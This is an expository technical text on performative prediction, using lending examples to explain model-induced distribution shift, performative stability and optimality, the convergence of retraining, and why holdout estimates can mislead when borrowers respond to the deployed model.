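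The behavioural assumptions are also strong, since every applicant is assumed to know the model exactly and to optimise in the same way. In the simulator, everyone makes the same change, including people who would get the loan anyway. Applicants who cared only about approval would change their records only if they were close enough to the cut-off to make it worthwhile, and then only as much as necessary. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that models that assume this produce sharp jumps in behaviour that often do not match what people do.

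Another rule in the literature, which assumes that applicants calculate much less, has rejected applicants copy the features of randomly chosen others. If p(z) is the original share of applicants of type z and r(z) is their probability of rejection, their new share is p(z) · (1 − r(z) + C), where C is the overall rejection rate. Suppose 40% of applicants have thin credit files and a 90% chance of rejection, while the other 60% have a 10% chance. Then C is 0.42, and the share with thin files falls from 40% to about 21% (own calculation). With the same loan records and model, the best-response rule and the copying rule can produce quite different populations, and the records alone are not enough to determine which rule is right.

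### Drift, interventions and bandits

Practitioners usually notice a changing population as concept drift, which is a change over time, from any cause, in the process that generates the data. Performative prediction covers only the drift that deployment causes. This narrower problem is more definite because the lender controls the cause.

In causal inference, D(φ) is called an interventional distribution, the population that would result if someone set the model to φ. This can differ from the population observed while φ was in use. If a lender switched to a stricter model because a recession had begun, defaults in the following year would reflect both the recession and the model, whereas D(φ) is supposed to reflect only the effect of the model. Causal studies usually estimate the effect of a given treatment, but Perdomo and colleagues were more interested in what happens when a lender keeps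 retraining its model on the populations that earlier versions produced.

Choosing a model also resembles a bandit problem, in which a gambler plays one slot machine at a time and sees only its payout. In the table above, a gambler who chose φ = 0.2 would learn only its performative risk, 0.194. The lender also sees the loans, so it can calculate that θ = 0.3 would have had a risk of 0.196 on them. It cannot calculate the risk of θ = 0.3 on the population that θ = 0.3 would produce, which is 0.184.

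### Where the framework departs from real populations

A distribution map is fixed and makes the population depend only on the deployed model, so a lender that deploys the same model in a boom and in a recession must get the same population both times. The basic version of the theory also leaves out the models of competing lenders. Borrowers respond to each model as if it were the first, even if the previous one drove some of them into default and damaged their credit records. Later versions let the new population depend on both the deployed model and the previous population.

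The framework also does not specify how long a population takes to settle. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that traffic may need only hours to adjust to new route recommendations, while borrowers may need years to learn how a credit model works. Data collected before the population settles come from neither the old population nor D(φ). In the earlier example of the lender that raised interest rates for flagged applicants, the model's error rate fell from 12% to 9%. If the lender had measured when only half of the flagged borrowers were on the new terms, it would have found an error rate of 10.5% (own calculation).

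The assumptions are therefore most plausible where people respond quickly and can start afresh each time, as drivers do. They fit lending rather poorly, although it is the field's usual example.

### Detecting drift that the model causes

A lender whose default rate has risen needs to know whether its model caused the increase. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) shows why ordinary drift detectors cannot be used to find out. In the paper's simulations, ADWIN, which monitors the data, often detected the drift but could not identify its cause. DDM, which monitors the model's error rate, missed the drift in every simulation because it raises an alarm only when errors increase, and a self-fulfilling model can become more accurate.

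Their own method, CheckerBoard, is a kind of experiment. It divides the values of a feature, such as income, into blocks and assigns a prediction to each block regardless of the evidence. Each time a set number of cases has passed, it reverses the predictions. Between reversals, it compares the first and last cases to see whether correctly labelled cases have become more or less common, and does the same for wrongly labelled ones. A statistical test then checks whether the two sets of changes differ. A recession would not normally start and stop in time with the reversals, so a consistent difference points to the predictions as the cause.

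In simulations where predictions made the predicted cases rarer, CheckerBoard raised an alarm in 4% of runs at the weakest level of feedback, in half of runs when the feedback was ten times as strong, and in all runs when it was a hundred times as strong. With no feedback, it raised an alarm in 10% of runs. Across all the experiments, the false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 20%, which Gower-Winter and colleagues consider low, although they set the test's significance level at 1%. When they added artificial feedback to real datasets, the method detected it almost perfectly in loan applications, except at the weakest level. It detected none in a set of card transactions where only 0.17% of cases belonged to the rarer class.

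A serious drawback of the method is that a lender would have to make some decisions by an arbitrary pattern. The method also works best before the normal model has had its full effect, because once the population has settled, there is no more drift to detect, even though the model may still be shaping every case. The simulated feedback changed only how often each kind of case appeared, never the outcome of a given case, so the experiments do not show that the method would detect a high interest rate causing defaults.

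Researchers can test whether a prediction itself changes the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention an evaluation of Wisconsin's early warning system for school dropout that used such a test. If the system works, a high-risk score should lower a pupil's chance of dropping out. But a fixed model gives the same score to all pupils with the same record, so the data don't show how such pupils would fare with different scores. Random variation in the scores would allow a direct comparison.

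### How much the lender knows about the map

Kehrenberg and colleagues classify distribution maps by how much access the model's owner has to them.

| Level | What the lender has |
|---|---|
| 1a | A limited number of cases from the populations of models it has really deployed |
| 1b | A simulator that generates as many cases as it likes for any model, but whose workings it cannot inspect |
| 2a | A formula for how each case responds to a model, and a sample of the original cases |
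| 2b | A formula for the probability of every possible case under any model |

The best-response rule x − εφ, applied to real loan records, belongs to level 2a. From level 1b upwards, the lender can estimate the performative risk of a model it has never deployed, but the estimate is only as accurate as the simulator or formula it relies on.

Real lenders are usually at level 1a, where observing each new population requires another deployment. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no one who has recorded a real distribution map as a dataset. Such a dataset would cover only the models someone had tried and would be useless for models with a different structure. Collecting it could also be expensive or unethical. Most experiments in the field therefore combine a real dataset with an invented population response. They can test whether a method works under that response, but they provide no evidence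 that real borrowers behave that way.

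## Performative stability and performative optimality

A lender that can observe borrowers only under models it has deployed usually retrains. It collects loans made under the current model, fits a new model to them, deploys that model and repeats the process once borrowers have responded. Retraining might lead to a model that another round would leave unchanged, or to the model with the lowest risk once deployed. These are the same model on a fixed population, but they usually differ when the population depends on the model.

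### The two definitions

A model φ is performatively stable if no other model does better on the population that φ produces:

Risk(φ, D(φ)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(φ)) for every model θ.

A model θ is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(φ, D(φ)) for every model φ.

Performative stability compares all models on one population, while performative optimality evaluates each model on the population it would produce. A stable model's performative risk can therefore be higher than an optimal model's, but never lower.

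Perdomo and colleagues point out that in strategic classification, an optimal model is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the lender moves first and chooses its model knowing how applicants will respond. A lender can have a stable model without knowing this. Its model is stable if no other model would do better on the current population.

### Both models in the coin example

The biased-coin example is simple enough that we can calculate both the performatively stable model and the performatively optimal one. In this example, model θ predicts a default probability of 1/2 + θx, while the true probability when model φ is deployed is 1/2 + mx, where m = μ + εφ.

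If an outcome is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, its average squared difference from a prediction q is p(1 − p) + (p − q)². The first term is randomness that no prediction can remove, and the second is the error of the prediction. Here p(1 − p) equals 1/4 − m² in both groups, and the squared error is (m − θ)². Adding them gives

Risk(θ, D(φ)) = 1/4 − m² + (m − θ)² = 1/4 − 2θ(μ + εφ) + θ².

For a given φ, only the term (m − θ)² depends on θ, so the best model on D(φ) is θ = μ + εφ. A stable model is the best model on its own population, so it satisfies θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε).

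To find the optimal model, we set φ equal to θ in the formula for the risk:

PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

If ε is below 1/2, this is a parabola with its lowest point at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the stable model is φ = 0.25 and the optimal model is φ = 1/3. If predictions had no influence on defaults (ε = 0), the best model would be φ = 0.2. This is also the static solution, the best model on loans made when the lender predicted 50% for everyone. The table shows the results for a lender that starts with φ = 0 and retrains (own calculations).

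| Deployed model | Default rates, little and large savings | Best model on this population | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% and 30% | 0.2 | 0.2500 |
| 0.2 | 74% and 26% | 0.24 | 0.1940 |
| 0.24 | 74.8% and 25.2% | 0.248 | 0.1886 |
| 0.248 | 75.0% and 25.0% | 0.2496 | 0.1877 |
| 0.25 (stable) | 75% and 25% | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 1/3 (optimal) | 76.7% and 23.3% | 0.267 | 0.1833 |

Each round of retraining divides the distance to 0.25 by five, so it falls from 0.25 to 0.05, 0.01 and then 0.002. The stable model predicts default rates of 75% and 25%, and these are the rates that result when it is deployed.

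The optimal model predicts default rates of 83% and 17% for the two groups, but once it is deployed, 77% and 23% default. Its risk is lower than the stable model's because it drives the two groups' default rates further apart, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict. A lender that deployed the optimal model and then retrained on the new loans would replace it with θ = 0.267, which has a risk of 0.179 on those loans, compared with 0.183 for the optimal model. Deploying θ = 0.267 would then change the population again and raise the risk to 0.186 (own calculation).

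### When retraining converges

Retraining works in the coin example because each round shrinks the remaining distance by the same factor. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this under three conditions:

- The distribution map is ε-sensitive.
- The loss is β-smooth. Its slope with respect to the model's parameters changes by at most β per unit of change in the parameters, and by at most β per unit of change in the case.
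- The loss is γ-strongly convex. For every case, it curves upwards in the parameters at least as much as a parabola with second derivative γ.

Let G(φ) be the model with the lowest risk on D(φ), so that one round of retraining replaces φ with G(φ). Then for any two deployed models φ and φ′,

‖G(φ) − G(φ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) · ‖φ − φ′‖.

If ε is smaller than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. After t rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)^t times the initial distance.

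The proof looks at the average slope of the loss at a single model, G(φ), on two populations. In the simplest case, where the best models lie inside the range of allowed parameters, it goes as follows:

1. On D(φ), the average slope at G(φ) is zero, because G(φ) has the lowest risk there.
2. The populations D(φ) and D(φ′) are at most ε‖φ − φ′‖ apart, and the slope changes by at most β per unit of distance between cases. On D(φ′), the slope at G(φ) is therefore at most βε‖φ − φ′‖.
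3. The risk on D(φ′) is lowest at G(φ′). Because of strong convexity, its slope grows by at least γ per unit of distance from there, so at G(φ) it is at least γ‖G(φ) − G(φ′)‖.
4. Steps 2 and 3 bound the same slope from above and below. Hence γ‖G(φ) − G(φ′)‖ ≤ βε‖φ − φ′‖, and dividing by γ gives the result.

A contraction is a map that brings any two points closer by at least a constant factor. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a contraction has exactly one fixed point, and applying the map repeatedly converges to that point. If retraining is a contraction, two different stable models cannot exist, because retraining would have to bring them closer together but would leave both unchanged.

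In the coin example, β/γ is 1, so the factor is ε = 0.2, and three rounds reduce the lender's distance from the stable model to less than 1% of its initial value. With a factor of 0.9, this would take 44 rounds (own calculation). Measuring income in different units would not improve the factor, because the resulting changes in ε, β and γ cancel out in εβ/γ.

### When retraining fails

If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample for each.

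The simplest example involves a threshold. A model is a single number θ between 0 and 1, and the loss is (y − θ)². The outcome y is always 0 if θ is at least 1/2, and always 1 otherwise. For example, a school district might predict the same dropout risk for all its pupils. If the prediction is 50% or more, the district gives everyone intensive help and nobody drops out. Otherwise, it does nothing and everyone drops out.

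No model is stable under this map. If the district predicts 50% or more, the best prediction on the resulting data is 0, and if it predicts less, the best prediction is 1. Retraining therefore alternates between 0 and 1, and each model is as wrong as it can be on the population it produces. However, θ = 1/2 is optimal, because nobody drops out, the loss is 1/4, and any other prediction has a higher loss. The map violates the first condition because the population jumps at 1/2, so no finite ε can bound the change.

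In the second counterexample, the population responds smoothly and as weakly as one likes, but the loss has no curvature. It is βyθ, where θ lies between −1 and 1, and the outcome after deploying φ is y = εφ. The risk is then

Risk(θ, D(φ)) = εβφθ.

If φ is positive, this is lowest at θ = −1, and if φ is negative, it is lowest at θ = 1. Unless the lender starts at exactly 0, which is the only stable model, retraining jumps between −1 and 1. A small ε does not help, because a straight line with any slope is lowest at one end. On a fixed population, a loss without strong convexity may only slow the search for the best model, but here retraining never reaches it.

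The lender can fix this by adding a penalty that gives the loss the curvature it lacks. With β = 1, ε = 0.1 and a penalty of 0.25θ², each round of retraining multiplies θ by −0.2, so θ goes from 1 to −0.2, then 0.04, and on towards 0 (own calculation). Perdomo and colleagues prove that a suitable penalty works for smooth convex losses in general if ε is below 1 and the parameters are bounded. Retraining then reaches a model whose performative risk is within a constant times √ε/(1 − ε) of the minimum. This model is stable for the penalised loss, but not necessarily for the original loss.

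A loss can also be strongly convex but have a kink, where its slope jumps. In the counterexample for this case, retraining oscillates between 2 and −1/(2ε).

The last counterexample meets every condition except the limit on how strongly the population responds. The loss is the squared loss and the outcome is 1 + εφ, so retraining replaces the model φ with 1 + εφ. If ε is 1, φ grows by 1 in every round and no stable model exists. If ε is 1.5, the model −2 is stable, but a lender starting from 0 moves to 1, 2.5 and then 4.75, getting further from −2 each round (own calculation).

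A stable model can therefore exist even when retraining cannot find it. Perdomo and colleagues show that one always exists if the loss is convex and continuous, ε is finite, however large, and the set of possible parameters is closed and bounded. Their proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a generalisation of the Brouwer theorem used in the early results on public forecasts. Like those results, the proof gives no method for finding the fixed point.

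### The credit simulation

Perdomo and colleagues' credit simulator shows how restrictive the condition ε < γ/β is in practice. It uses 18,357 loan records with 10 features, 3 of them strategic. The lender fits a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a default probability. The lender also penalises large weights, which makes the loss strongly convex with γ = 1000/18,357, or about 0.054.

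In this setting β is at least 2, so γ/β is at most 0.027. Applicants lower a strategic feature by ε times its weight, so for a weight of 0.8 the theorem covers changes of up to about 0.02 standard deviations (own calculation), which is a very small response. The change in the earlier example was 0.4 standard deviations, far more than the theorem covers.

Only one of the values Perdomo and colleagues tried for ε, 0.01, met the condition for retraining. They also tested repeated gradient descent, which moves the parameters a small step toward lower risk after each deployment instead of fitting a new model from scratch. None of the values met their condition for that method. Both methods still converged for small ε and diverged for large ε, and when retraining converged, it needed only a few rounds.

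Thus, at least for gradient descent, the simulation converged where the theory did not guarantee convergence. One likely reason is that γ includes only the curvature that the penalty guarantees for every record, while the logistic loss adds more curvature when averaged over many records.

Perdomo and colleagues also ran a version with only two features, both strategic, so they could plot the performative risk of every model. Retraining stopped close to the optimal model when ε was small, but jumped back and forth across the plot when ε was large.

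### How far a stable model can be from the optimum

Retraining leads to a stable model at best, so it matters how much worse than the optimum such a model can be. Let L_z be the rate at which the loss can change with the data: for any model, moving a case by a distance of 1 changes its loss by at most L_z. If the loss is γ-strongly convex and the map is ε-sensitive, every stable model θ_S and every optimal model θ_O satisfy

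‖θ_O − θ_S‖ ≤ 2L_zε/γ.

The bound follows from comparing the two models, which are a distance d apart, on the population D(θ_S). The stable model θ_S has the lowest risk on this population, so by strong convexity the risk of θ_O is at least γd²/2 higher. Changing the population from D(θ_S) to D(θ_O) lowers the risk of θ_O by at most L_zεd, because the two populations are at most εd apart. This drop must be at least γd²/2, since θ_O would otherwise have a higher performative risk than θ_S. So γd²/2 is at most L_zεd, and dividing by γd/2 gives the bound.

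In the coin example, γ is 2. Only outcomes change, and switching one from 0 to 1 changes the loss by at most 1, so L_z is 1. The bound is therefore 0.2, while the actual distance between 1/4 and 1/3 is 0.083.

A lender cares most about how much more risk the stable model carries than the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues bound this difference by 2L_zε(L_θ + L_zε)/γ, where L_θ is the maximum rate at which the loss changes with the parameters. In the coin example L_θ is 2, which gives a bound of 0.44. This bound is useless, because predicting 50% for everyone has a risk of only 0.25. The true difference is 0.004 (own calculations).

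A stable model can also be optimal. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) describes a route whose travel time depends on the weather and on the forecast. Suppose the trip takes 30 minutes in sunshine and would take 40 in rain, but each minute that the forecast adds to the usual 30 deters enough drivers to shorten the trip by 15 seconds. A forecast of 38 minutes on rainy days is then correct, because 40 − 0.25 × 8 = 38. The stable model forecasts 38 minutes in rain and 30 in sunshine, so its risk is zero and it is also optimal.

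A stable model can even have the highest performative risk of any model. Suppose the two groups in the coin example would not differ without a model (μ = 0) but respond strongly to predictions (ε = 0.6). The performative risk is then 1/4 − 0.2θ². The only stable model is θ = 0, which predicts a 50% chance of default for everyone and has a risk of 0.25. Every other model has a lower risk. For example, θ = 0.5 predicts certain default for one group and certain repayment for the other. 80% of the first group and 20% of the second then default, which gives a risk of 0.20.

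A lender that started with θ = 0.5 and retrained would move to 0.3, then to 0.18, and continue towards 0. Its performative risk would rise from 0.200 to 0.232 and then 0.244, even though each new model was the best one for the current loans (own calculation). Because ε is below 1, the theorem guarantees that retraining will converge, but not that it will improve the lender's predictions.

Perdomo and colleagues use a similar variant of the coin to show that the performative risk can curve downwards even if the loss is strongly convex, which makes optimal models hard to find. In the variant with μ = −0.22 and ε = 0.9, where θ may lie between 0 and 0.5, the performative risk rises from 0.25 at θ = 0 to 0.31 at θ = 0.275, then falls to 0.27 at θ = 0.5. A lender that started at θ = 0.4 and made only small changes that lowered its risk would end up at θ = 0.5 and miss the better model at θ = 0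 (own calculation).

### Immediate and delayed deployment

The results so far assume that the lender knows each population exactly, but in reality it has a finite number of loans from each. With finite data, Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee requires a number of loans per round that grows exponentially with the number of recorded attributes. With eleven attributes (ten features and the outcome), halving the tolerated distance from the stable model would take about 2,000 times as many loans (own calculation).

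Mendler-Dünner and colleagues avoid this by analysing stochastic gradient descent, which changes the parameters slightly after each case, in the direction that would have reduced the loss on that case. The steps get smaller over time so that the randomness of single cases averages out. The lender can deploy the changed model after every case, which the paper calls greedy deployment, or process many cases from the same population first, which it calls lazy deployment.

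Both converge to the stable model if ε is smaller than γ/β. With immediate deployment, the expected squared distance from the stable model after k cases shrinks in proportion to 1/k, as is usual on a fixed population, but the bound depends on γ − εβ instead of γ. If εβ is 90% of γ, only a tenth of the curvature remains, and the guarantee requires about a hundred times as many cases as it would if the population did not respond to the model (own calculation).

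With delayed deployment, the lender nearly finds the best model for the current population before each deployment, so it approximately follows the path of full retraining. The number of cases between deployments must grow over time. If it grows with the square of the number of deployments so far, reducing the expected squared distance to 0.0001 takes on the order of 100 deployments and a million cases. Immediate deployment would need about 10,000 deployments and 10,000 cases (own calculation, ignoring constants).

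Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found in experiments that whether immediate or delayed deployment works better depends on how strongly the population responds. When they estimated the mean of a normal distribution that shifted with the published estimate, immediate deployment did better if the response was weak, and delayed deployment did better if it was strong. They found the same pattern in the credit simulator, where immediate deployment was preferable at ε = 0.001, within the range that the theory covers, and delayed deployment was far better at ε = 100, well outside that range.

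In the same paper, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that gradient descent on full populations converges for ε up to γ/β, and gave examples in which it fails beyond that point. Perdomo and colleagues had proved convergence with very small steps only for ε below γ/(β + γ), and did not know whether it also held between that value and γ/β.

Both strategies assume that the first case after a deployment already comes from the new population. Borrowers respond too slowly for that, and a lender learns whether a loan will default only after months or years. The lender can therefore hardly use immediate deployment, and even 100 deployments could take longer than the model remains useful.

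### Stability in mixtures of models

When a population responds strongly, a single stable model may not exist, as under the threshold map, or may be hard to find. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding a stable model is PPAD-complete once εβ/γ exceeds 1 by a fixed margin, even if the loss is smooth and strongly convex. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, often by a fixed-point argument, but nobody knows an efficient general method for solving them.

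*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids both obstacles by letting the lender choose at random among several models. Each applicant responds to the model that the lender uses. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have done better, on average, on the populations that its models produce.

Their method uses algorithms from online learning, where a learner repeatedly picks a model, sees a case and incurs the model's loss on it. The learner's regret after H rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight, on the same cases. With a no-regret algorithm, the regret per round goes to zero as H grows, for every sequence of cases, even if an opponent picks each case after seeing the learner's model. A population that responds to the model is no harder for the learner than such an opponent, so the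 result needs no condition on the distribution map.

Let φ₁, …, φ_H be the models that a no-regret algorithm deploys, and let each case come from the population of the model in use. Farina and Perdomo prove that, in expectation over the cases, every model θ satisfies

average of Risk(φ_t, D(φ_t)) ≤ average of Risk(θ, D(φ_t)) + regret/H,

where both averages run over all H rounds. A lender that picks one of the H models at random for each applicant therefore has a mixture that is stable up to a margin of regret/H.

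The proof is short. In round t, the lender draws one case from D(φ_t) and can calculate how much more φ_t loses on it than θ does. This difference is an unbiased estimate of Risk(φ_t, D(φ_t)) − Risk(θ, D(φ_t)), because the lender chose φ_t before it saw the case. The errors of these estimates therefore sum to zero in expectation. The observed differences add up to at most the regret, so their average is at most regret/H.

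The margin shrinks like (log H)/H for strongly convex losses and like 1/√H for losses that are merely convex. The result also covers the ordinary squared and logistic losses without a penalty, which are not strongly convex for every single case. It extends to several competing lenders and to populations that depend on the whole history of deployed models.

One algorithm with this property for strongly convex losses is retraining on all past cases instead of only those from the latest deployment. Under the threshold map, the best model for all past cases is the average outcome so far. If a district starts by predicting 0, everyone drops out, so it predicts 1, and then nobody drops out. The average is now 1/2, and predicting 1/2 again leads to no dropouts, so the next prediction is 1/3. After that, the predictions are 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching 1/2. The table compares the mixture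 of all these models with the best single prediction for the same outcomes (own calculations).

| Rounds | Average loss of the mixture | Loss of the best single prediction | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.444 | 0.250 | 0.194 |
| 100 | 0.275 | 0.250 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 0.253 | 0.250 | 0.003 |

The mixture becomes stable, as the theorem predicts. Retraining on the latest outcomes alone would instead alternate between 0 and 1 with a loss of 1 in every round, so its margin would stay at 0.75 no matter how long it ran.

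Farina and Perdomo note that nearly all models in the mixture end up close to the optimal prediction of 1/2, although stable mixtures are not optimal in general. They also think the theorem explains why common learning methods prevent runaway feedback loops. In this example, however, the population never settles. From the third round on, the outcome alternates between no dropouts and only dropouts, and the district keeps predicting about 50% for outcomes that its own prediction makes certain. Its risk is no lower than that of a coin toss. The mixture is stable only in the sense that no other fixed prediction would do better on the pooled data.

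Two applicants with identical records could also receive different scores by chance, which a lender might have trouble justifying to them.

### What the lender can check

To check whether its deployed model φ is stable, a lender can collect loans made under φ, fit the best model it can to some of them and compare the two models on the rest. If the new model does not beat φ by more than the sampling error, the data give no reason to replace φ, although a better model may still exist. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

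Optimality is much harder to check than stability. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that stability is a property of a single model, whereas optimality also depends on how every other model would perform on the population it would produce. The lender has not seen those populations.

The coin example shows how little one can learn about this from the current data. Suppose the lender has deployed φ = 0.25 and finds default rates of 75% and 25%. Many values of μ and ε fit these rates. The table shows three examples (own calculations, with θ no larger than 0.5).

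| μ | ε | Performative risk of φ = 0.25 | Optimal model | Its performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1875 | 1/3 | 0.1833 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1875 | 0.5 | 0.1000 |

The deployed model is stable and produces the same population in all three cases. But it is optimal in the first case, nearly optimal in the second, and has almost twice the lowest possible risk in the third. Making more loans under φ = 0.25 would only give more precise estimates of the same default rates.

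Loans made under a different model would help tell the cases apart, because with φ = 0 the default rate among applicants with little savings would be 75%, 70% or 60%, depending on the case. But two deployments are enough here only because the example has a known formula with two unknown numbers, and no such formula is available for real borrowers.

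## Why the holdout guarantee does not cover a model-dependent population

A lender can try only a few models on real borrowers, so it will usually compare new models on loans it has already made. Suppose it collected its holdout loans while model φ was in use and has followed the rules of the reusable holdout, querying the loans only through Thresholdout and staying within the algorithm's budget. It now wants to know how well a new model θ will predict defaults once θ has replaced φ.

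### From the theorem to a claim about deployment

The lender might reason as follows:

1. The holdout loans are independent draws from one population, D(φ).
2. The lender has learned about them only from Thresholdout's answers and has overfitted fewer than B times.
3. By Theorem 25, the answer about θ is therefore within τ of Risk(θ, D(φ)), with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. Future applicants will come from the same population as the holdout loans, so D(θ) = D(φ).
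5. The answer is therefore within τ of the performative risk, PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

When the lender treats the answer as a forecast, it assumes that D(θ) = D(φ). This assumption is not part of the theorem, and it is false if borrowers respond to the model. The conclusion could still be true by luck, because it only requires the two risks to be equal. In the biased-coin example, the model θ = 0 predicts a 50% chance of default for everyone, so its risk is 0.25 on every population.

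The theorem is correct, but it is about Risk(θ, D(φ)). This quantity is useful because retraining minimises it and the lender needs it to check whether φ is stable. When θ = φ, it is also the performative risk, so the lender has a full guarantee for the model it already uses, but no such guarantee for any replacement.

Thresholdout would not detect this. If the lender split its loans at random, the training and holdout loans both come from D(φ), so their averages for θ will be close however much borrowers later respond to it. Even a fresh sample of loans made under φ would give about the same figure.

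Max-information seems to offer a solution, because Dwork and colleagues prove their results about it for every probability distribution over datasets. Their theorem also covers any kind of error that depends only on the dataset and the analyst's choice. The lender could therefore call a holdout set misleading about θ if the average loss of θ on it differs from PR(θ) by at least τ. If the answers reveal at most b bits, the lender picks a model about which its holdout set is misleading with probability at most 2^b · p, where p is the highest probability that the holdout set is misleading about any one model fixed in advance.

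As the holdout set grows, p falls rapidly if the target is Risk(θ, D(φ)), but rises towards 1 if the target is PR(θ) and the two risks differ by more than τ. In the coin example with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the model θ = 0.2 has an expected loss of 0.210 on a holdout set from D(0), but its performative risk is 0.194. For τ = 0.01, about 95% of holdout sets with 2,500 loans are misleading about this model (own calculation). The guarantee is then useless even if b is 0, meaning that the lender has learned nothing from the holdout set. When Dwork and colleagues apply the theorem, they measure the error from the expected value under the distribution that produced the dataset.

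### A bound with two terms

The lender can still say something about PR(θ) if it knows how strongly the population responds. Let a be Thresholdout's answer about the loss of θ. Its distance from the performative risk is at most the sum of two distances:

|a − PR(θ)| ≤ |a − Risk(θ, D(φ))| + |Risk(θ, D(φ)) − Risk(θ, D(θ))|.

Theorem 25 limits the first distance to τ. For the second, if the map is ε-sensitive, the two populations are at most ε‖θ − φ‖ apart, and each unit of distance changes the average loss of θ by at most L_z. Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ,

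|a − PR(θ)| ≤ τ + L_zε‖θ − φ‖.

The second term does not depend on the number of holdout loans, the number of questions, the budget or the noise. A larger holdout set reduces τ, and more noise can reduce the part of τ that comes from adaptive choice. If a lender knew D(φ) exactly, τ would be 0 but the second term would be unchanged.

*Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) uses the second term to bound the risk of models that nobody has deployed, and accounts for sampling error separately. It also shows how much the old loans narrow the bound. A lender that knew only the performative risk of φ could place PR(θ) only to within (L_θ + L_zε)‖θ − φ‖ of it, where L_θ limits how fast the loss changes with the parameters. Evaluating θ on the loans made under φ removes L_θ from this margin. In the coin example with φ = 0 and θ = 0.2, the margin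 falls from 0.44, which is useless, to 0.04 (own calculation).

The bound requires θ and φ to have the same parameters, so it does not apply if the lender replaces a scorecard with a neural network. It also requires a loss that changes gradually with the data. The 0-or-1 loss fails this condition if applicants can alter their records, because a tiny change can move someone across the cut-off and make a right prediction wrong.

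For such losses, Jagadeesan and colleagues mention measuring the distance between populations by total variation instead, which is the smallest share of cases one has to change to turn one population into the other. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the risk cannot change by more than that share. In the earlier example of the lender that charged flagged applicants a higher rate, the higher rate caused 3% of all borrowers to default, and the model's error rate fell from 12% to 9%, the largest change this bound allows.

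Lenders often have holdout loans made under several past models. If the loans are random draws from a mixture of the populations D(φ₁), D(φ₂) and so on, the theorem applies to the mixture, and the second term becomes L_zε times the average distance between θ and the past models, weighted by each model's share of the loans.

*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) divides the error similarly for predictions that change the sample, the population or both. Its bounds contain terms that shrink as the sample grows and a performative term that depends on the share of cases that change in response to predictions. When only the sample changes, the bound goes to zero as the sample grows only if this share also goes to zero.

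They illustrate this with the records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Two weeks later, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them (3%). They treat these changes as a response to a model that assigns people to job training, and refit the model to the changed records. With 95% confidence, the refitted model's loss in the original population would exceed its training loss by at most about 0.01 from sampling plus 0.29 from the changes. That margin is wide compared with the loss of 0.69 from predicting 50% for everyone (own calculation).

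The 0.29 is an upper limit, not a measured error. Rodemann and colleagues call the exercise a mere illustration, because a real application would need historical records of predictions, which are usually unavailable. The exercise also reverses the lender's situation, because the sample changed rather than the population. In a second calculation, they simulated a job centre that assigns between 1% and 50% of job seekers to training. The guarantee on what the centre learned from the job seekers' data weakened as it assigned more of them.

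### A holdout set that ranks the models in reverse

The coin example shows that the second term can matter more than any sampling error. The lender has used φ = 0 so far and has unlimited holdout loans from that time. The table compares three candidates: the best model for the old loans, the stable model and the optimal model (own calculations).

| Model θ | Holdout result, Risk(θ, D(0)) | Performative risk | Difference | Bound on the difference |
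|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2100 | 0.1940 | 0.0160 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | 0.2125 | 0.1875 | 0.0250 | 0.050 |
| 1/3 | 0.2278 | 0.1833 | 0.0444 | 0.067 |

The holdout set ranks the three models in the reverse of their order after deployment. It puts θ = 1/3 last because that model's predicted default rates of 83% and 17% are much too extreme for the old loans, where the rates are 70% and 30%. Deploying the model would move the default rates towards its predictions.

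From the formula for the decoupled risk, the difference between the holdout result and the performative risk is

Risk(θ, D(φ)) − PR(θ) = 2εθ(θ − φ).

With φ = 0 this is 0.4θ², so the holdout set underrates a model more the further it is from φ.

Collecting more holdout loans makes the lender more likely to choose the wrong model. If the lender compared only θ = 0.2 and θ = 1/3, it would pick the worse model, θ = 0.2, about 81% of the time with 25 loans, about 92% with 100, and practically always with 2,500. The error bars also become more misleading as the number of loans grows. With 100 loans, the range within two standard deviations of the expected result for θ = 0.2 is 0.173 to 0.247, which includes the performative risk of 0.194. With 2,500 loans, the range is 0.203 to 0.217, which excludes it (own calculations).

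The holdout results in this table are all too pessimistic, but holdout results can also be too optimistic. Suppose the lender offers easier terms to applicants with a high predicted risk, which makes the predictions less accurate. The coefficient in the formula changes from 0.2 to −0.2, but the sensitivity is still 0.2 because a distance has no sign. The holdout result for θ = 0.2 is again 0.210. After deployment, the default rates move closer together, to 66% and 34%, and the performative risk is 0.226.

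We cannot predict the direction of the error just from knowing that predictions are self-fulfilling. If the lender has been using φ = 1/3 and tests a coefficient of θ = 0.2, the holdout result is 0.183, below the performative risk of 0.194 (own calculation). The old model had pushed the two groups further apart than θ = 0.2 will, so the old loans were easier to predict.

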